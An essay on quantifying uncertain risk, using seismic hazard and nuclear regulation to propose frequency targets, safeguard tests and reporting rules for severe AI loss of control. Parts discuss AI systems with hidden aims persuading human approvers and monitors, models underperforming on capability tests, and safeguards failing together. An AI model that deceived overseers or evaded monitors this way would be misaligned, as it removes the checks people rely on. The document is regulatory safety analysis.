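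In *Against Fractiles*, a reply to Abrahamson and Bommer, Roger Musson argued that fractiles, or percentiles, describe the analysts' doubts and that the mean is the hazard. One reason to distrust percentiles is that they depend on which uncertainties the analyst treats as doubt and which as chance, as the worked tree illustrates. The tree treats the strength of safeguards as unknown but fixed. If safeguards instead held or weakened at random from year to year, the analyst would average the two cases within each branch. The mean would stay at 0.0026, but the 84th percentile would triple to 0.012 and the 95th would fall from 0.02 to 0.012.

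The US NRC's 1997 guidance for new reactors used the median seismic hazard, on which the Livermore and EPRI studies agreed better than on the mean. Its 2007 guidance switched to the mean.

Abrahamson and Bommer were right that a single poorly supported branch can dominate the mean, as one expert's estimates nearly did at Yucca Mountain. But a percentile ignores extreme branches whether or not they are well supported. If the worked tree's highest frequency were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the mean would rise about eightfold and the 84th percentile would not change. A high percentile can also be less cautious than the mean. Moving 0.1 of the weight at node B from the tenfold to the thirtyfold branch would lower the 84th percentile to 0.00074, less than half of the new mean.

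The mean therefore seems the better basis for the requirement, provided that the analysts also show which branches produce it and justify them. Using the mean assumes that the weights are close enough to probabilities for someone to bet on them, which Marzocchi and colleagues deny. A regulator that wants extra protection may still prefer a high percentile, but it should present that as a policy choice, because the tree cannot determine how cautious to be.

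### Where the number comes from

A *sensitivity chart* shows which doubts matter most. The analyst fixes one node at each of its branches in turn, leaves the other nodes as they are, and recalculates the mean. Each node gets a horizontal bar from its lowest result to its highest. The chart is often called a tornado diagram, because the longest bar goes at the top and the shortest at the bottom. For the worked tree, the bars would have these ends:

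| Node | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| B: how quickly incidents become rarer | 0.000008 | 0.0084 |
| A: whether a severe event is possible | 0 | 0.0038 |
| C: whether safeguards hold | 0.0009 | 0.0044 |

The bars for nodes A and C are about the same length on an ordinary scale, although settling node A could eliminate the risk and settling node C could change it only fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, which hazard analysts often use, node A's bar would have no left end because zero has no logarithm. The chart also leaves out combinations of answers, so its highest value is 0.0084, although the risk reaches 0.02 on one end branch where two pessimistic answers are both right.

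Analysts also break the hazard down by source, which they call *disaggregation*. In the earlier example, one fault 10 km from the site ruptures once a century, and another 30 km away ruptures every ten years. The nearer fault accounts for about 84 percent of the frequency of shaking above 1 g, but under the same ground-motion model, the distant fault accounts for about 89 percent of the frequency of shaking above 0.1 g. An engineer at that site should therefore worry more about the distant fault when protecting window glass and more about the nearer one when protecting a reactor.

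The same could be true of AI systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that consumer assistants cause 3.6 incidents a year costing at least $1 million, and that these incidents become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. Agents that maintain widely used software cause only 0.4 such incidents a year, but theirs become only ten times rarer with each tenfold increase. The software agents would then cause a tenth of the incidents costing at least $1 million and 99 percent of those costing at least $1 billion. A regulator that looked only at incident counts could easily assign its inspectors to the wrong systems.

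### Six levels of detail

Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell sorted the ways of treating uncertainty into six levels in *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996). The examples here apply her levels to AI.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a failure could happen | An agent could escape its test environment |
| 1 | The worst case | Human extinction |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The loss if an agent misused every system it can reach |
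| 3 | A best estimate | The worked tree's median, 0.00002 a year |
| 4 | One probability curve that averages over rival models | The mean hazard curve, which gives 0.0026 a year at $1 billion |
| 5 | A family of curves, one for each rival model | All seven end branches with their weights |

More detail is not always worth the effort. If the worst case is tolerable, as it is for a translation program without tools or a network connection, the assessment can stop at level 1 and doesn't need a logic tree. Level 4 is enough to calculate an expected loss, but only level 5 shows whether the assessors agree. An expensive requirement for an event that nobody has observed needs level 5, because the companies paying for it will ask which assumption led to the requirement.

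### Credible ranges and merely wide ones

A range is credible if someone can explain both ends. For the top of the worked tree's range, an assessor would need to describe how moderate incidents grow into billion-dollar ones and give evidence that this happens as easily as assumed in the tenfold branch. For the bottom, the assessor would need to name a barrier that prevents that growth. The Yucca Mountain expert who widened his range equally in both directions would have struggled to explain its upper end.

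Analysts can also make a range too wide by adding caution at every step. Suppose a loss is the product of three independent factors, each with the same lognormal spread. An analyst who multiplies their 95th percentiles gets a figure at about the 99.8th percentile of the loss, which the loss has only about a one in 450 chance of exceeding. A reader who mistakes it for the 95th percentile will overestimate the danger.

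A wide range can protect the analyst more than the public, because nobody can prove wrong a forecaster who puts the annual frequency between zero and one. A useful range excludes something that people could observe. The worked tree's most pessimistic branch has about two incidents a year that each cost at least $10 million. If that branch were right, the chance of eight or more such incidents in one year would be only about 1 in 900, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that the true frequency is higher than on any branch of the tree.

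### The Groningen gas field

The Dutch government closed Groningen, Europe's largest gas field, partly because of the risk of an earthquake larger than any recorded there. Production began in 1963, and people first felt earthquakes in the 1980s, in an area with little or no history of them. DeDontney, Gans and colleagues (2016), in *Maximum Magnitude of Induced Earthquakes in the Groningen Gas Field*, counted 271 earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or above by January 2016. The largest, near Huizinge in August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6.

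The field's operator, NAM, at first used a single maximum magnitude of 6.5 in its hazard studies. Bommer and van Elk explain in *Comment on "The Maximum Possible and the Maximum Expected Earthquake Magnitude"* that analysts got this figure by assuming that one earthquake released all the strain energy from the compaction of the entire field at the end of its life. Measurements showed that earthquakes released only a small part of the strain. A breakdown of the hazard showed that it came mainly from much smaller earthquakes, so the maximum at first had practically no effect on the results. It became a concern when analysts turned to rarer events, which they needed for comparison with Dutch safety targets.

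In March 2016, 36 experts met in Amsterdam for a three-day workshop, and a panel following SSHAC principles then drew a logic tree for the maximum. Its conclusions reduce to three values:

| Maximum magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.430 |
| 5.2 | 0.461 |
| 6.6 | 0.109 |

The panel allowed for ruptures that stay mostly inside the gas reservoir and for larger ones that break out of it and release natural stress in the surrounding rock.

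The weight of 0.109 is the probability that the ground can produce a magnitude 6.6 earthquake, not the probability that one will happen. DeDontney and colleagues, who worked for the NAM shareholder ExxonMobil, warned against confusing the two in their own tree. They assigned a 20 percent probability that ruptures could leave the reservoir, and explained that this did not mean 20 percent of earthquakes would do so. Even if larger earthquakes were possible, they expected only about 1 event in 1,000 to exceed magnitude 4.5.

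The panel gave a combined weight of 57 percent to its two higher values for the maximum magnitude, both above 5. Between 1995 and 2015, the field had about 12 earthquakes a year of magnitude 1.5 or above. If that rate had continued, with b equal to 1 and the panel's values as sharp cutoffs, the chance of a magnitude 5 or larger earthquake would, by a rough calculation, have been only about 0.1 percent a year. That may still be too high for people living in unreinforced brick houses, so correcting the misreading does not by itself show that the government was wrong to close the field.

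A second panel met in 2022, and the closure followed in October 2023. Bommer and Verdon report that a key part of the justification was that nobody could rule out an earthquake of magnitude 5 or above, which would release more than 100 times as much energy as the largest on record. They point out that the European hazard model gives natural earthquakes in the same area a maximum magnitude above 6, yet they know of no alarm about that figure in the Netherlands.

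Ten months after the closure, Bommer, van Elk and Zoback argued in *Estimating the maximum magnitude of induced earthquakes in the Groningen gas field* that the final distribution was too cautious. They thought it overstated how large earthquakes inside the reservoir could be and, more importantly, how likely they were to trigger larger ones outside it. They proposed a maximum magnitude between 3.6 and 4.1.

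Charles Vlek, a decision researcher at the University of Groningen, answered them in *Comment on "Estimating the Maximum Magnitude of Induced Earthquakes"* (2025). He agreed that there were good reasons to revise the 2022 assessment, but called the timing and authorship of the criticism "remarkable". Bommer is at Imperial College London, and NAM has partly funded his work on Groningen. Zoback is a geophysicist at Stanford. Van Elk worked for NAM in 2017, when he and Bommer defended the first panel. They wrote then that it would be irresponsible to ignore the considerable uncertainty the panel had found, and rejected a narrower estimate by other researchers on that ground. They may have had good scientific reasons to favor a narrower range later. An author's employer doesn't determine whether an argument is right, but readers need to know who paid for the work to decide how far to trust either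 position.

Vlek also suggested that the panel may have been deliberately cautious, as a costly precaution under uncertainty. If a panel has already added caution to its distribution and the regulator using it adds a safety margin, they count the same caution twice, perhaps without noticing. Vlek wanted clearer explanations of what an expert's weight means in practice and how a possible earthquake differs from an expected one.

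Vlek expects that the field will probably never exceed its 2012 record now that production has ended, so future events are unlikely to settle the argument. Similarly, if a developer withdrew an AI model over a feared disaster, it would remain unknown whether the model could have caused it.

### Britain's single number

The regulator behind Britain's 2019 fracking moratorium had even less information. It asked for a maximum magnitude specific to the Lancashire site, but the British Geological Survey's figure was a single value, 6.5, with no weighted alternatives. Bommer and Verdon trace that value to the European model's most likely maximum for quiet areas. The government said it imposed the moratorium because nobody could accurately predict the probability or magnitude of earthquakes linked to fracking.

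A Canadian study of fracking at Fox Creek also allowed for a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, but as the highest of the possible maxima in a logic tree. The tree gave 70 percent of its weight to maxima no more than 0.6 above the largest earthquake observed there. Readers can see from these weights that 6.5 was considered an outside possibility, whereas they could not tell from the British figure whether 6.5 was likely, barely conceivable or somewhere in between.

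The government closed the Groningen gas field even though experts had assigned weights to the possible values of its maximum earthquake magnitude. Those weights do not show how often a damaging earthquake will happen, and readers can mistake the maximum for a forecast when a report leads with it. If an AI developer writes that a $100 billion loss is possible, it should give the yearly chance of such a loss in the same sentence.

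### How AI developers word the risk

Developers' public risk reports describe risk mainly in words rather than numbers. The summary of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of high-stakes sabotage by the company's models as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research as "very low". For novel chemical and biological weapons, it gives "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which at least separates the estimate from the doubt about it. The summary attaches no frequency to any of these ratings. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a threshold in deaths or dollars.

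Words like these can hide large disagreements. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. For rare events the range can be much wider. The worked tree has a median of 0.00002 a year and a mean of 0.0026 a year, and most people would call both "very low".

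Anthropic considers both the risk that its own systems add to everyone else's and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Many hazard studies lack this distinction, which is useful because ten developers could each honestly describe their own contribution as very low while the industry's total was ten times higher.

In an April update about a more capable model, Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" but added that it was higher than before. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited its recent incidents and was also less confident in part of its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early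 Signs* (2026) also describes growing uncertainty. Readers cannot tell from a change from "very low" to "low" whether the central estimate rose, the range widened, or both. Numbers would let them distinguish these cases, because extending the top of a range raises the mean even when the median stays the same.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as a chain of claims graded by likelihood, including the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Four supporting arguments each reach only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Independent arguments can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them does alone. But several of these depend on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and they all fail if that claim is wrong. Readers cannot tell from the grades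 how much this shared premise weakens the conclusion.

OpenAI often describes possibilities, as it did in its comments on the July incident. Axios reports that the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This may be a sound reason to wait, but like the Dutch government's reason for closing Groningen, it describes what could happen without indicating how often harm would follow. Touzet and colleagues make a related complaint about the industry's reliance on capability scores, which they regard as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

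Companies are hard to compare because each grades itself in its own words, so "low" at one may mean the same as "very low" at another. A common outside assessor could help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot exercise.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have sometimes agreed with Anthropic's ratings but not with its reasons. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low. But it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. The evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

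The sharper dispute, in November, was about how to report an estimate close to a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's own work is a plausible cause. Acceleration is a different quantity from loss of control, but Anthropic tracks it partly because rapid automated research by AI systems with dangerous goals could end in catastrophe.

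In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

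The public wording matched the central estimate but still misled readers, because they learned which side of the threshold the estimate was on but not how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

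*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's estimate of progress as roughly twice the earlier pace, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. Because the interval includes the threshold, readers can see that the evidence does not settle whether the true value is above or below it.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

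The terms of a review also matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Without that disclosure, a reader might mistake a light review of one document for an independent investigation.

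### A reporting checklist

A report on the risk of severe loss of control should meet these requirements:

- Define the event and the unit of exposure. Name the models and safeguards that the estimate covers, and give a date after which nobody should rely on it.
- Give the mean annual frequency first, with the median and the 84th and 95th percentiles beside it. If the text also uses a word such as "low", attach a number to the word.
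- Publish every end branch with its weight. For a very large tree, publish the branches that contribute most to the mean, and explain why the largest contributor deserves its weight.
- Include a sensitivity chart, label its scale, and test the most important nodes together as well as one at a time.
- Break the frequency down by type of deployment, for moderate losses as well as for losses above $1 billion.
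- Give the yearly chance of any maximum loss wherever the maximum appears. Explain in plain words that a branch's weight is not the chance that the event will happen.
- Explain both ends of the range. Record any deliberate caution separately, so that the regulator does not add it again.
- If the estimate is near a threshold, state how near, and give the chance that the true value is on the other side.
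- State whether the estimate, the range or both have changed since the last report.
- List the evidence that the company withheld, and have an outside reviewer state whether the conclusions depend on it. Disclose who employs and pays the authors and reviewers, and whether anyone could have blocked publication.

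## Turning an uncertain estimate into a requirement

To turn a mean frequency of 0.0026 a year into a requirement, a regulator must first decide how low the frequency has to be, then translate that limit into something an engineer can design and an inspector can check. American nuclear regulators have done both for earthquakes, and they have added rules in case the hazard estimate is wrong.

### How a reactor gets its design earthquake

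General Design Criterion 2, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A*, requires designers to consider the most severe natural events reported around a site and to add "sufficient margin for the limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the historical data. A short record is therefore a reason to require more protection, but the criterion doesn't specify how much.

NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) uses a method from ASCE 43, an engineering standard for nuclear facilities, to calculate the ground motion a plant should be designed for. The goal is for earthquakes to cause significant permanent deformation in a plant's safety equipment no more than once in 100,000 years on average. Core damage should be rarer, because deformed equipment often keeps working.

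The analyst reads two values off the mean hazard curve, the shaking exceeded once in 10,000 years and the shaking exceeded once in 100,000 years. Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio AR. The design level is the once-in-10,000-years shaking multiplied by a design factor:

DF = max{1.0, 0.6 × AR^0.8}

Suppose the two values are 0.2 g and 0.5 g. AR is then 2.5, the factor is about 1.25, and the design level is 0.25 g. If the values at another site are 0.2 g and 0.3 g, the formula gives 0.83, so the minimum factor of 1.0 applies and the design level stays at 0.2 g. The plant at the first site has to be stronger because shaking far above 0.2 g is more likely there. If AR is above 4.2, the formula's assumption about the shape of the hazard curve fails, and the analyst sets the design level at 45 percent of the rarer shaking instead.

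A plant designed for shaking expected about once in 10,000 years can meet a goal of equipment deforming no more than once in 100,000 years, because equipment is usually stronger than its design requires. The NRC assumes that equipment built to its design rules has less than about a 1 percent chance of unacceptable performance at the design level of shaking, and less than about a 10 percent chance at one and a half times that level. If equipment strength follows a lognormal distribution that just meets both limits, equipment at the first site would deform about 0.9 times in 100,000 years. With a design level of 0.2 g, it would deform about 1.6 times in the same period and miss the goal.

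*Generating seismic design basis spectra* reports that the engineers' society has since reissued the standard with a different way of calculating the factor. The principle is still useful for AI because it converts an unobservable frequency into a strength that an inspector can check.

### Protection against a wrong estimate

The design earthquake at a reactor's foundation must have a peak acceleration of at least 0.1 g, whatever the hazard study finds. If the study gave 0.04 g for a seismically quiet site, the plant would still have to withstand 0.1 g. This minimum was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026.

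A comparable minimum for AI could require every agent with network access to have a complete activity log, a spending limit and an off switch that staff have tested. A developer would have to provide these even if it considered severe loss of control impossible, because the burden is small compared with the harm that would follow if the developer were wrong.

The NRC also has rules for *beyond design basis* events, which are more severe than those a plant must fully withstand. One rule requires a plant to survive a total loss of alternating-current power for a set time and then recover. After a tsunami caused such a loss at Fukushima in 2011, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable equipment for cooling their reactors. These measures are useful whether or not the hazard study predicted the event.

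AI developers have no agreed equivalent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool had flagged the agents' activity. If a threshold had been written in advance, such as any unapproved connection to the internet, the staff could have stopped the test without having to judge whether the activity was serious enough.

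### Who chooses the target, and on what grounds

Seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes will shake a reactor, but seismology can't determine how often is acceptable. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability for an AI system and the conditions under which it applies, and that engineers then test whether the system meets it. Separating these roles matters because a developer that sets its own limit can choose one it already meets. An expert panel shouldn't set the limit either, because its members are chosen for their knowledge of AI, not elected to decide how much risk the public should bear.

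Regulators usually justify a target in one of three ways. The simplest is to compare it with risks that people already accept. According to the NRC, the goal of 1 in 100,000 came from risk analyses of existing plants. An earlier NRC guide similarly based its limit on how likely earthquakes were to exceed the design level at 29 sites with fairly recent designs. Aviation's limit for critical functions, one failure in a billion hours, is about 1 in 114,000 per year of continuous operation, close to the nuclear goal.

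No AI system has a comparable record of public acceptance. People use AI agents, but they have not knowingly accepted a particular chance of a billion-dollar failure. A regulator could borrow the nuclear or aviation figure but would have to explain why an agent that writes software should be as reliable as a reactor's cooling system.

A regulator can also weigh costs against benefits. If each severe event cost $1 billion, lowering the worked tree's mean from 0.0026 to 0.0001 a year would prevent an expected loss of about $2.5 million a year. The roughly 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved to security and related work would cost $75 million a year at $500,000 each. Preventing severe loss of control would justify that expense by itself only if the average event cost at least about $30 billion, though the engineers also prevent ordinary break-ins. The result depends heavily on the average size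 of a severe loss, which is one of the least certain numbers in the analysis.

The third approach is to require developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Britain's safety regulator generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, companies must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule pushes companies to improve even when nobody trusts the estimate, but gives them little certainty about when they have done enough.

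The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing a similar rule in July 2026 to reduce subjectivity and "unnecessary burden", according to Pillsbury, a law firm. The rule requires radiation doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable". The proposal would keep the limits on doses. For AI, it probably makes sense to combine a fixed target with a duty to adopt cheap precautions, because the estimate that a developer compares with the target could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

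A target must also specify what it applies to, such as one developer or the whole industry. If it allows each of ten developers an average of one severe event every 10,000 years, it allows the industry one every 1,000 years.

### What AI rules require now

No jurisdiction appears to have set a target frequency for severe loss of control. Levy and Perl's review of the EU, China, the US, South Korea and the Council of Europe's AI treaty found no such target. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists setting risk criteria and deciding whether a risk is acceptable among the stages of risk management with unresolved problems.

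The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the nuclear approach. For loss of control, developers of the most capable models must analyze how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and define measurable criteria for accepting the risk. They must also include a safety margin for the limits of their assessments and safeguards, much as Criterion 2 does for short earthquake records. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not simply go ahead. However, developers write the criteria themselves, usually in terms of what a model can do, and may give their estimates in words instead of numbers. Signing the Code is voluntary but is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

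California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that the law and New York's RAISE Act define such a risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. California's definition covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The threshold sets how severe an event must be, but neither law limits how often one may happen. Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

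California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, so the law is only as strict as those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

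Loss of control was one of the weakest areas. Stelling and colleagues describe the companies' mitigations for it as "vastly underdeveloped", and most frameworks proposed research directions where the reviewers wanted safeguards. The scores reflect what companies put in writing, so a company with good unwritten practices could score badly. But a regulator cannot enforce unwritten practices, and many of the written ones give companies a lot of discretion, often saying that they "may consider" pausing development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

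The frameworks are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026 without having set one. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds based on expected harm, but their worked example for cyberattacks uses illustrative values they chose themselves. They do not treat loss of control as a separate category.

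### Applying a target to the worked tree

Suppose a regulator limits each developer to a mean annual frequency of 1 in 10,000 for severe loss of control, and the worked tree describes one developer. The tree's mean of 0.0026 would have to fall about 26-fold, although its median of 0.00002 is already below the limit. The branches below the limit have 51 percent of the weight, so the assessors think the developer is slightly more likely than not to be safe enough already. The regulator would still require the reduction because the branches with the other 49 percent raise the mean above the limit.

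The developer requires a person to approve any action that affects outside systems, and adds a monitor that halts an agent when it does something suspicious. Suppose each safeguard stops nine in ten of the failures that would have become severe. Either one alone would lower the mean to 0.00026, which is still too high. If they fail independently, both together would lower it a hundredfold, to 0.000026, about a quarter of the target.

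But the two safeguards may share a weakness. The reasoning that would have misled Anthropic's monitors, for example, might also persuade the person approving the action. If a shared weakness defeats both safeguards in 5 percent of cases, and they work independently in the rest, the mean is as follows, with the tree's starting value taken to one more digit:

0.05 × 0.00265 + 0.95 × 0.0000265 ≈ 0.00016

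The developer's figure of 0.00016 exceeds the target by more than half. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 5 percent of cases that defeat every safeguard already contribute about 0.00013. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once, so having several gave much less protection than their number suggested. A third tenfold safeguard without the weakness would cut the figure to 0.000016. The developer would do better to add something that does not depend on anyone believing the agent, such as a network connection that physically cannot reach outside systems.

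The regulator can now write a requirement that an inspector can check. Together, the safeguards may let through at most 3.8 percent of dangerous attempts, which is the target divided by the mean. This limit corresponds to the reactor's 0.25 g. To test it, agents could make realistic attempts to get past both safeguards. By the rule of three, about 80 independent attempts without a success would show with 95 percent confidence that the safeguards meet the requirement. Even safeguards that together let through only 1 percent of attempts would fail this test more often than not, so it would be fairer to allow at most one success in about 125 attempts.

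Such a test is far more practical than waiting 30,000 system-years, because it measures the safeguards and takes the frequency of dangerous attempts from the logic tree. However, the test is informative only if its attempts resemble the ones that would matter in practice, and the 3.8 percent limit is too lenient if the tree's mean estimate is too low.

### Safeguards that help on every branch

Some safeguards reduce the risk only if a particular account of the danger is correct. The earlier extension of the worked tree, which gave a weight of 0.05 to a system that hides its aims, is a useful test because half of its mean of 0.005 comes from that one branch. The table shows how several requirements would change the mean, again with invented effects:

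| Requirement | Mean annual frequency |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0050 |
| Keep existing safeguards from weakening as models improve | 0.0033 |
| Test for hidden aims, cutting the risk tenfold on that branch only | 0.0028 |
| Limit agents' access, cutting the risk tenfold on every branch | 0.0005 |
| Limit access and add a second independent tenfold safeguard, both effective on every branch | 0.00005 |
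| The same two safeguards, if neither works against a system with hidden aims | 0.0025 |

Even a perfect test for hidden aims would leave the mean about 25 times too high. Limiting agents' access reduces the mean twice as much as the imperfect test does, so it is the better choice unless it imposes more than twice the burden. Its burden could well be greater, because the limits would apply to every agent, including the harmless ones, and would make many of them less useful.

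Stix and colleagues recommend concentrating on measures of this kind because researchers do not yet understand which abilities or tendencies of AI models lead to loss of control. Their advice covers where a developer uses an AI system, what tools the system has, and what it may do with them. For each tool, the developer should ask whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it, then grant only the permissions the task requires. For example, a coding agent that only fixes bugs doesn't need the password for publishing software.

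These limits reduce risk only on the branches where they hold. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed people into giving them more access. The last row of the table shows that two safeguards that work well against careless agents would miss the target by a factor of 25 if a system with hidden aims could talk its way past both. A regulator should therefore ask how each safeguard would perform on the worst branch before crediting it with a tenfold reduction on every branch.

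Measures that help on only one branch can still be useful. If developers found evidence of hidden aims and the assessors raised that branch's weight from 0.05 to 0.3, the branch would account for about 90 percent of the mean, and a test for hidden aims would become one of the most valuable safeguards.

### Capability triggers

Most company frameworks use *capability triggers* instead of frequencies. These triggers require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Stelling and colleagues explain that a good trigger pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection that the company must then meet. If the company cannot meet the standard, it should pause development or deployment. They also recommend setting triggers early, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

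Triggers let developers of weak models skip safeguards they do not need, and a company can test a model's abilities before any harm occurs. But a company cannot use a trigger alone to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also needs a risk model to explain why the required protection would keep severe events below a stated frequency.

A 2026 NRC proposal would use a different kind of trigger, dividing reactors into two tiers by whether an unmitigated release would expose someone at the site boundary to more than 25 rem of radiation. Draft guidance would sort them further into five categories, each tied to earthquake design requirements. An AI regulator could similarly grade agents by the damage they could do if every safeguard failed. An agent that can alter software used by thousands of companies would face strict requirements even if it scored poorly on tests of dangerous abilities.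 Grading by potential damage would also be harder to game than a capability test, on which a model might deliberately underperform, though the regulator would have to allow for agents extending their own access.

A trigger based on what developers observe can come too late. If a safeguard takes six months to build, and a developer begins work only when a finished model crosses the threshold, the developer must either hold the model back for six months or run it without the safeguard. Anthropic's policy on AI-accelerated research avoids this problem by also counting expected acceleration. On November 10, 2026, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models.

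An expected trigger depends on the company's own forecast, which outsiders can rarely check, so a company that wanted to delay could forecast slower progress. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues prefer a threshold based on the observed rate of progress, which an auditor can measure. A regulator could use both, requiring developers to start building a safeguard when they expect to cross a threshold and to have it working before they use a model that has crossed it. Nobody would have to prove the forecast right, because a false alarm would at worst mean building the safeguard early.

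### The cost of asking too much

Strict requirements can do harm too. If they keep a reactor from being built, the region may burn more coal. Strict limits on AI could delay useful medical research or the tools that companies use to fix their security flaws. If no developer can show that it meets a requirement, that requirement may also encourage paperwork more than safety.

The US government believes that nuclear regulation has gone too far in this direction. A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would define design basis and beyond design basis events in the regulations, and draft guidance would set numerical thresholds between them. Applicants could depart from the General Design Criteria, including Criterion 2, without requesting an exemption.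 *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a second proposal would grade earthquake requirements by risk. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reported that the July proposal was not yet final in September and expected two related rules to be final in February 2027.

The NRC estimates that the July proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year. These savings show that the present rules are expensive, but whether the rules are worth their cost depends on how much safety the public would lose under the proposal.

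In the worked tree, each further step toward safety takes more work and prevents less loss. Meeting the target of 1 in 10,000 a year prevents an expected loss of about $2.5 million a year, if each event costs $1 billion. Tightening the target to 1 in 100,000 would prevent only another $90,000 a year. The developer would need a third independent safeguard that reduces the risk tenfold, and the safeguards together could let through no more than 0.38 percent of dangerous attempts. Showing this would take about 800 successful tests instead of 80. If the average severe event cost $100 billion, the tighter target would prevent another $9 million a year and might be worth the extra work.

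A requirement can also become too strict if safety margins are added at more than one step. Suppose the expert panel doubles its estimate to be safe, the developer halves the credit it claims for its safeguards, and the regulator sets the target at half the level it considers acceptable. The developer would then have to be eight times safer than anyone intended. The EU Code's safety margin could cause the same problem if the risk estimate already contained one. The regulator should add the margin once, in the target, and publish its size so that critics can challenge it.

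## Defending the requirement in law and against its critics

A company that must spend millions to meet a limit on severe loss of control may ask a court to strike it down, and its lawyers will point out that such a loss of control has never happened. Judges in Europe and the United States have heard similar objections to rules on antibiotics, gasoline and workplace chemicals. Their rulings show what a regulator needs to put in writing before it acts.

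### Europe: more than conjecture

In December 1998, the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors also used such drugs against human infections, and the Council feared that resistance would pass from animals to people, although nobody had proved a link. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, sued.

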